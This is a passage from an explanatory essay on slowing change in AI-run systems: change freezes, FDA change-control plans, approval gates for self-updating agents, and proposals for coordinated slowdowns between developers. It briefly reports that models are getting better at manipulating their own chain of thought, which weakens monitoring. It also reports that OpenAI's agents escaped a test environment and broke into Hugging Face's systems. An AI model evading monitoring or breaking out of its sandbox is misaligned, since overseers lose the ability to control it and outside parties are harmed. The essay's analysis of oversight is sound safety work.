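This was at most a partial freeze, since changes could still go ahead. It addressed at least one known cause of failure, because the documents attribute the March 5 failure to a change that someone released without formal approval.

Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that the documents also mentioned a trend of incidents linked to "Gen-AI assisted changes", and NDTV reports that Amazon's AI assistant Q contributed to the failure on March 2. Amazon denies that AI-written code caused any of the incidents. The company says only one of them involved AI tools, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also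 denies that junior and mid-level engineers now need a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change.

These accounts are partly compatible, because a person can make a damaging change on an AI agent's advice even if no AI wrote the code. Amazon describes the cause as a user error that its systems allowed to spread too far, which plays down the agent's part in producing the advice. As at Millstone, the underlying fault was a record that no longer matched the system it described. Stricter review might catch the next such mistake, but somebody still has to correct the wiki.

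The 90 days would have ended in June 2026. Amazon does not appear to have published what it learned, including whether failures became rarer or which controls it kept. The case therefore shows that a large company will accept slower changes after costly failures, but it does not show that slowing down restored anyone's understanding.

### What a freeze costs

A fixed AI model gradually becomes less accurate because the world it deals with changes. New kinds of cases appear that were not in its training data, such as returns sent to the tax office that claim a new credit. The right answer to an old kind of case can also change, as it would if the tax law changed. People who cheat also adapt, and if the audit model stays the same for months, they have longer to discover which returns it doesn't flag.

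The size of the loss depends on how fast the right answers change. Suppose a model is right in 95% of cases, and each week the right answer changes for 0.1% of cases. In the worst case, its accuracy would fall to 94% over ten weeks, which is how long Microsoft says the Windows halt lasted. Over 27 months, the length of Unit 3's shutdown, it could fall to about 83%. The office could limit the loss by freezing the model's weights and code while still updating the tax rates and other facts the model looks up. But new facts can also change the system's decisions, so findings about those decisions would need rechecking.

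Security fixes are harder to postpone. If someone discovers a way to break into a frozen system, attackers can use it until the freeze ends. Any long freeze therefore needs exceptions for urgent repairs, and these don't have to defeat its purpose. In the earlier example of updates every five hours, letting through only one update in 20 would raise the share of findings that still hold after 30 days from 24% to about 93%. Keeping the exceptions rare is difficult, because a team that wants to release something has a reason to call it urgent.

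Postponed changes also tend to arrive together. Medicare's new outpatient payments started in August 2000, and a new payment method for home health care, which Congress had delayed by a year, followed in October. At Millstone, the company deferred less important work on Unit 3 until after the restart. Callan reports that the company planned to deal with the whole backlog by the end of the next refueling, due to begin about ten months later.

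If developers keep working during a freeze on a fast-changing AI-run system, releasing all their updates at once afterward could undo all the benefit. In the earlier model, a team needed a freeze of about 79 days to raise its share of the necessary knowledge from 26% to 80%. About 379 updates would be waiting by then, and releasing them together would reduce the team's share to about 2%. If people need to understand the system after the freeze as well as during it, the company also has to pause development, as Microsoft did, or release the backlog slowly enough for people to follow.

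Finally, users of an essential service cannot go without it until a study is finished. Connecticut got through Millstone's shutdown because it could import electricity and restart old power stations. An office that has handed its work to AI may have no such backup, especially if the people who used to do the work have left. A change freeze disrupts users much less than a shutdown, but they may have to wait for improvements, as Medicare's patients did.

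### Necessary or chosen

None of the four cases shows that a freeze is logically necessary for understanding. Reactor engineers rebuilt design records at running plants, and Microsoft later moved much of its security work into normal development. Medicare comes closest to showing that a freeze was necessary in practice, because it had a fixed deadline and a limited number of people who knew the software. Millstone and Windows support the weaker claim that stopping helps.

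Stopping changes helped mainly by freeing people to study the system. A nuclear plant changes slowly, and a few modifications a month would not have made Sargent & Lundy's findings obsolete. The 8,500 people at Microsoft had been writing the code, and once they stopped, they could spend all their time examining it. In terms of the earlier model, the halt raised the study rate at least as much as it lowered the decay rate. A company could get part of that benefit by assigning more people to study its systems, but the people who know a system best are usually busy changing it.

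AI agents now write much of the code at some companies, so this link is weaker than it was in 2002. Halting the agents would not by itself free many engineers, but it would give the people who review their work a chance to catch up. AI can also shorten the study, since much of the work on reactor records consisted of finding, reading and comparing documents, which AI models can now do far faster than people.

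### Systems with no design to recover

People designed reactors and Windows, so engineers could usually recover missing knowledge from a drawing, a calculation or a retired colleague. Sargent & Lundy could call something an error because a document said what the plant should be like. People don't design the weights of an AI model in this way, and no such document exists for them, so investigators who freeze a model have time to study it but must do so without design records.

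The prompts, code, tools and connections around the model are more like a power plant than the model is. People wrote or approved many of them for reasons they may still remember, and staff could recover those reasons as the utilities did. Staff could also sign off on every file in these layers, as was done for Windows, as long as each file has someone able to judge it.

For the model itself, the way the utilities handled missing calculations is a better guide. They did not always reconstruct the original reasoning, and could rely on a pump if tests showed that it delivered enough water. The tax office could similarly write down what its model must do, test whether it does so, and set limits in other software for the cases where it fails. A freeze of a few weeks would keep the test results valid while staff finished testing. But pumps obey known physics, so engineers can work out how one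 will behave between two tested pressures. The tax office has much less basis for assuming that its model will treat an unfamiliar tax return like the ones in the test.

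## Slowing change through approval checks and agreed slowdowns

A company can also let a system keep changing but set a change gate, a rule that each update must pass a stated check before it takes effect. Amazon, for example, required reviews for 90 days in 2026. A gate applies to one system at a time, but some AI developers have also discussed slowing down together, so that the models behind all these systems improve more slowly. Either remedy can give people more time to study a system, though they may not use it for that.

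### Approving changes before they exist

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one of the most developed gates for AI. Makers of medical devices, including diagnostic software, generally need its authorization before they sell a device, and again before any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Applying again after every retraining would be slow. Under a law from December 2022, a maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan in its application. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can later make the changes it describes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

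- Description of modifications: each planned change, the reason for it, how often updates will come, and whether people or software will carry them out.
- Modification protocol: how the maker will gather data, retrain, test and release each change, with pass marks set in advance.
- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the maker will limit the risks.

Suppose a company sells a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might let it release a version retrained on new photographs only if that version finds at least 95% of the cancers in pictures from hospitals that supplied no training data. The company could not use the plan to turn the program into a test for another disease, because changes must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself, and suggests limiting how far those updates can go.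 If a company departs from its plan, the FDA can take legal action, including seizing the device.

The rules also limit how far the standard for new devices can drift. Many makers get authorization by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under a plan, they must compare the new device with the version that existed before those changes. A changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

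The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 with the same three parts, but few makers use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes research led by Patryk Dabek, which found that only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices the agency authorized from 2023 to 2025 had a plan. The researchers see a missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect unidentified barriers. Another possibility is that most makers don't retrain their devices often enough to need a plan.

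A plan works best when the maker controls the model and can list the changes it expects. Both are harder with generative AI, which accepts open-ended requests and often relies on another company's model. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The agency's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says it is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. According to a summary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is asking how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to a model they don't control. It is considering responses ranging from having the maker document a change to requiring authorization first.

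The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Part of the study would then take place while patients already depend on the device. The agency received more than 500 comments, with conflicting advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, argues in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that a framework that is too strict or too loose could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

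The European Union's AI Act also exempts planned changes from reassessment. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, must be assessed for compliance with the law, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after its release, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications. For many high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so no outside authority has to approve the planned changes.

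Most of the Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in products such as medical devices. There is therefore hardly any experience of how these rules affect the pace of updates.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. The fine-tuning that broke many of Duan's probes would fall far below that threshold.

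The UK's medicines regulator also supports advance plans, although British device law doesn't yet provide for them, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalized principles for adopting them.

### Gates for agents that rewrite themselves

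FDA staff can review a plan before any of its changes happen. An agent that may change its own instructions after every job needs an automatic approval check, and researchers tested several such checks in 2026.

In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) let AI agents trade in simulated markets based partly on real price data. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the agents revised their "skills", written advice to themselves. At each update, an agent proposed new versions of a skill, and a rule decided whether to adopt one. The researchers compared an open rule with a strict one that checked for improvement and for losses on earlier cases. They then tested all the proposals on market episodes that had not been used in the adoption decisions.

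| | Open rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Validation agreed with the later test | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| Accepted updates that later proved useful | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements missed | 0% | 16.5% |

The strict rule halved the rate of harmful updates, but its validation results predicted later performance barely better than chance. Lin and colleagues conclude that it made the agents more stable mainly by accepting fewer updates. In a related comparison, the share of update opportunities that led to a change was 61 percentage points lower under strict acceptance. This was still worthwhile because the agents did better in unfamiliar conditions and lost less of what they had learned earlier.

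Letting an agent propose four versions instead of one produced better candidates but worsened performance in unfamiliar conditions. A weak check that chooses among more candidates has more chances to pick one that only looks good. But market prices are noisy, so validation may predict later results better for tasks such as fixing a program.

A strict gate can also block repairs. For example, an update might remove the office agent's faulty rule about approval by telephone. The updated agent would refuse payments it used to approve, so a gate that counts each refusal as a lost ability would reject the update.

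Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, show how a gate can stop all learning. They simulated a robot that pushes objects and has to learn a series of tasks. Before each update, the gate compared the old and new versions on matched trials to check that success on earlier tasks had not fallen by more than five percentage points. One standard statistical method needed 4,229 matched pairs for each comparison, even if both versions behaved identically on every trial. Three comparisons would take 25,374 trials, more than the largest budget the researchers allowed. With this method, the gate accepted no updates, harmful or otherwise, and the robot succeeded in 31.4% of the final tests, the same rate as without any learning.

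A better method counts only the trials in which the two versions produce different results. If an update made the robot fail in 5% of cases where it used to succeed, the chance of seeing no such failure in *n* trials would be

0.95ⁿ.

After 117 trials this is about 0.25%, so 117 identical results are enough to clear an old task. With a budget of 2,000 trials per update, the improved gate accepted 37% of the updates, and the robot's final success rate rose to 59.6%. None of the accepted updates broke the rules, but the gate missed 60% of the opportunities to make a good update.

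The value of such a gate depends on the updates it receives. A robot that practiced old tasks while learning new ones reached 100% without any gate. One that trained only on the latest task forgot most of the others and ended at 28.1%, worse than if it had learned nothing. The simulation was deliberately simple, and real updates are more likely to affect several skills at once.

A gate's decision also depends on which earlier version it compares the new one with. In an example from Ma and Wu, success on a task rises from 30% to 90% and then falls to 26%. A gate that always compares with the first version and tolerates a loss of five points would accept the fall. But if it compared only with the previous version, it could accept a loss of four points at each of ten updates, or 40 points in all. Ma and Wu suggest raising the standard whenever tests show that a new version is at least as good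 as the old one.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) combines several of these precautions. The agent's proposed update stays fixed while an audit tests it on fresh data. The update must improve performance on a goal chosen beforehand, keep protected abilities close to a stable reference, and obey mandatory rules, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. An update that passes goes first to a limited part of the live system. Lonkar has not tried this on a real agent, and points out that restoring an earlier version cannot undo the agent's past actions in the outside world, such as payments.

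### Passing a test and understanding a change

These automatic gates don't require anyone to understand an update. An FDA plan does require some understanding, because the maker has to justify each planned change and assess its risks. But a retrained program can be released once it reaches the pass marks, even if nobody can explain how its new weights produce the result. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* says that, under the discussion paper's ideas, a changed generative device would be "re-benchmarked against the same capabilities". The FDA also asks whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring.

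The discussion paper bases its approach to testing partly on how human clinicians are licensed. Examiners don't need to know how a doctor's brain works, because they know from long experience that a person who reads one set of X-rays well will probably read similar ones well. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, warns in *An Alien Mind* that people can't assume AI applies what it has learned to new situations as a human would. An updated model might therefore pass the same examination as its predecessor but behave differently in cases the examination doesn't cover.

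A gate based only on tests can still help people understand the system by reducing the number of changes they have to follow. In the earlier example of updates every five hours, a team's knowledge settled at 26% of what it needed. Rejecting 60% of the updates would raise this to about 46%, provided the accepted updates were no more disruptive than the rejected ones.

A company could also check whether staff understand an update before approving it. Before seeing the test results, staff would have to predict which behaviors the update will change and which will stay the same, and the update would go ahead only if they were mostly right. This would take staff far more time. If each review took two days, one team could approve about 180 updates a year, while Cursor at its fastest could produce about 1,750.

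Such a gate would make people's working speed the limit on the whole system. Anthropic explains the general problem with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of a process becomes *k* times as fast, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

times as fast. Suppose human review takes a fifth of the time needed for an update, and AI makes all the other work ten times as fast. Updates then come only about 3.6 times as fast, and no improvement in the other work could raise this above five. A company whose rivals let AI do the reviewing would be under heavy pressure to do the same, which is one reason to consider slowing several developers at once.

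### Proposals for slowing together

In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* raised the possibility that the whole field should slow development to study AI systems more carefully as they get closer to recursive self-improvement, in which they design and build their own successors. OpenAI did not ask for a slowdown at that point. It said safety research could help the world decide whether to slow down, and that the leading developers should agree on safety principles and ways to reduce racing. It wanted AI at around the then-current level to spread widely with little additional regulation, so such a slowdown would mainly concern future models.

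In September 2026, Pachocki went further, describing large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and are becoming harder to interpret. OpenAI has relied heavily on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. This monitoring is getting less reliable because models now mix their reasoning with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise, are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing out any reasoning.

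He therefore believes that no developer has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards, which he would like outside auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. He comes close to claiming that slowing is necessary in practice. Outsiders can't check much of his evidence because it comes from inside OpenAI, but he is also warning against a race that his own company is helping to lead.

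*When AI builds itself*, from the Anthropic Institute, a group within Anthropic, sets out what a meaningful pause would require:

- Several well-resourced developers at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agree to stop under the same conditions.
- Each of them can verify that the others have stopped.
- The agreement specifies what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but it thinks this would mostly change who is in the lead. Verified participation by the other leading developers is such a demanding condition that the company can support a pause with little prospect of having to pause soon. It has promised to work on the missing verification systems, and that work will be a better test of its commitment than its stated support for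 a pause.

### Verifying a pause

The Institute cites the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that rivals can check on each other. American and Soviet inspectors counted missiles and visited bases and factories. The methods and trust behind such treaties took decades to build, and this one ended in 2019 after the United States accused Russia of breaking it. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and they use general-purpose equipment.

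The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' requests, so an inspector who finds a data center running at full power still can't tell whether it is training a model. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were computing, which developers regard as a trade secret. A slowdown is harder to check than a complete pause because some large training runs are allowed, so someone has to measure the size of every run and add them up.

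The incentive to cheat is also strong, because a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. If inspectors would catch a hidden run half the time, the penalty would have to be at least as large as the gain from a successful run to deter cheating. When the gain is a lead in a technology this important, that penalty might be larger than any court or treaty body could impose.

Even perfect verification of training runs would cover only the models. The people responsible for the tax office's audit system would have fewer new models to study, but they would still need approval checks for changes to the rest of the system.

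### The case for continuing at full speed

If only the more cautious developers slow down, the most capable models will eventually come from companies that take safety less seriously. Anthropic acknowledges that this could leave everyone less safe. People could also end up knowing less about the most powerful systems, since a careless developer is unlikely to study its models closely or let outsiders do so.

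Pachocki thinks defense is the strongest reason to continue development. AI models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems, and defenders need models good enough to find the weaknesses before attackers do. In the first weeks of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, its model Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. If the model had been delayed, someone else could have found them first.

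Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls Pachocki's argument circular because his answer to the danger of powerful AI is more powerful AI. It would be circular if OpenAI were the only company building such models, but a developer that expects its rivals to continue has to choose between two risks. The Glasswing results also complicate the case for speed. Anthropic reports that the main difficulty has already shifted from finding vulnerabilities to repairing them quickly enough, and more time would help with the repairs.

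Slowing down might even delay understanding. Pachocki thinks people are unlikely to soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models generalize, at least without help from more powerful AI. He points out that general AI progress has produced useful safety methods, such as chain-of-thought monitoring, which came from work on reasoning models. Anthropic describes an experiment on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's results and the best that training on correct answers could achieve. Agents based on Claude closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

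Better models can speed up both the study of AI-run systems and changes to them. If the next generation doubled the pace of study and raised the pace of change by only half, people would be better off with it. Nobody has measured which would speed up more. But plenty of useful research could continue during a slowdown without a more powerful model, because developers could keep using today's models, and much of the research on whether findings still hold after updates has used models far smaller than the best ones.

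Opponents of a pause also worry that if chips and ideas accumulated during it, developers could train a much more capable model as soon as it ended. That would be like releasing the whole backlog after a change freeze, but across the industry. A pause could also push research underground or into countries with weaker rules.

### What a delay costs

Estimates of the harm from delay vary enormously depending on which losses they include. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding region of the universe loses at least 100 trillion potential human lives. He was writing about advanced technology in general, and his figure assumes that settlement is possible and that failing to bring future people into existence is a loss. On the same assumptions, he concluded that safety matters much more than speed, and calculated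 that lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

For a single system, people can compare the costs more directly. Let *b* be the benefit per year of an update, *d* the length of the delay in years, *p* the chance that the extra study finds a serious fault, and *h* the harm that the fault would otherwise have caused. The delay is worthwhile if

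*p* × *h* > *b* × *d*.

Suppose an update to a hospital program would save 1,000 lives a year, and reviewing it takes three months. During the review, 250 people would die whom the update would have saved. If the review has a 5% chance of finding a serious fault, that fault would have to kill more than 5,000 people to justify the delay.

Few faults would do that much harm if staff could notice them quickly and switch back to the old version, but a hidden fault in a program that thousands of hospitals use might. This supports strict approval checks for changes that are hard to detect or undo, and lighter ones for the rest. If patients are waiting for an improvement to a program they already have, rather than for a whole new one, *b* is only the difference between the two versions, which is usually much smaller.

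### Who sets the pace

Slowing AI developers would achieve less if other factors determine how fast AI affects society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on the models' capabilities. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They would put the effort into reforming institutions and making society more resilient.

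Hospitals, courts and ministries take years to change how they work, whatever AI can do. Anthropic agrees in part, noting that an AI, however intelligent, would have to wait decades to learn what a drug does over decades of use. If most organizations are already slow to adopt AI, they may have time to build up the necessary understanding without any agreement among developers.

This protection is weaker once an organization has handed work over to AI. The organization needed time to reorganize the office, retrain staff and change the rules, but the next model can arrive as a routine update from the supplier. Some of the agent builders whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed had already seen their systems change this way. After adoption, the supplier decides how quickly the system changes unless the organization can keep the old version or put the new one through its own approval check first.

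Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If this continues, AI will speed up the parts of studying a system that have a clear test, such as finding the setting that crashed a program, but people may still have to do much of the work of explaining why the system tends to make one kind of decision rather than another.

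### What slows down and who uses the time

A developer can slow its internal research without slowing its releases. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and Kahn reports that this included some training of its latest models. Yet by mid-August OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, and in early September it released a major new model, GPT-6 Astra. The pause may have made particular training runs safer, but it didn't stop the company's research, and users still had to get used to a new model.

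A developer could also do the opposite and release models less often while building new ones as fast as before. Users and outside researchers would have more time with each version, but that alone helps little if each release contains all the changes accumulated since the last one. Outsiders would also fall further behind the models the developer's staff were using. The staff would gain no study time, because their models would keep changing at the old speed.

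Slowing both gives everyone more time, but someone still has to spend it on study. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, treats restraint in developing capabilities separately from progress on safety and the evaluation of risk. A developer could hold back its next model and put the free staff and chips into advertising or cheaper service. The earlier model shows how much this matters for a team that starts with 26% of the knowledge it needs and whose system then changes half as fast:

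| What happens to study during the slowdown | Share of the needed knowledge |
|---|---|
| The team studies half as fast, because staff move to other work | 26% |
| The team studies at the same rate | 41% |
| The team studies twice as fast, because other staff join it | 58% |

In the first case the slowdown has all its costs and does nothing for the team's understanding.

The conditions for ending a slowdown could influence how developers use it. If it ends on a fixed date, they can wait it out, but if it ends only when their staff can predict how a model will behave in situations they have not seen, they have a reason to assign people to study it. They might also push for easy tests, so someone outside the companies would have to choose the situations and judge the predictions. The agreement would also have to set aside money and staff for this study, since the companies would otherwise have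 reason to keep their best people working on the next model.
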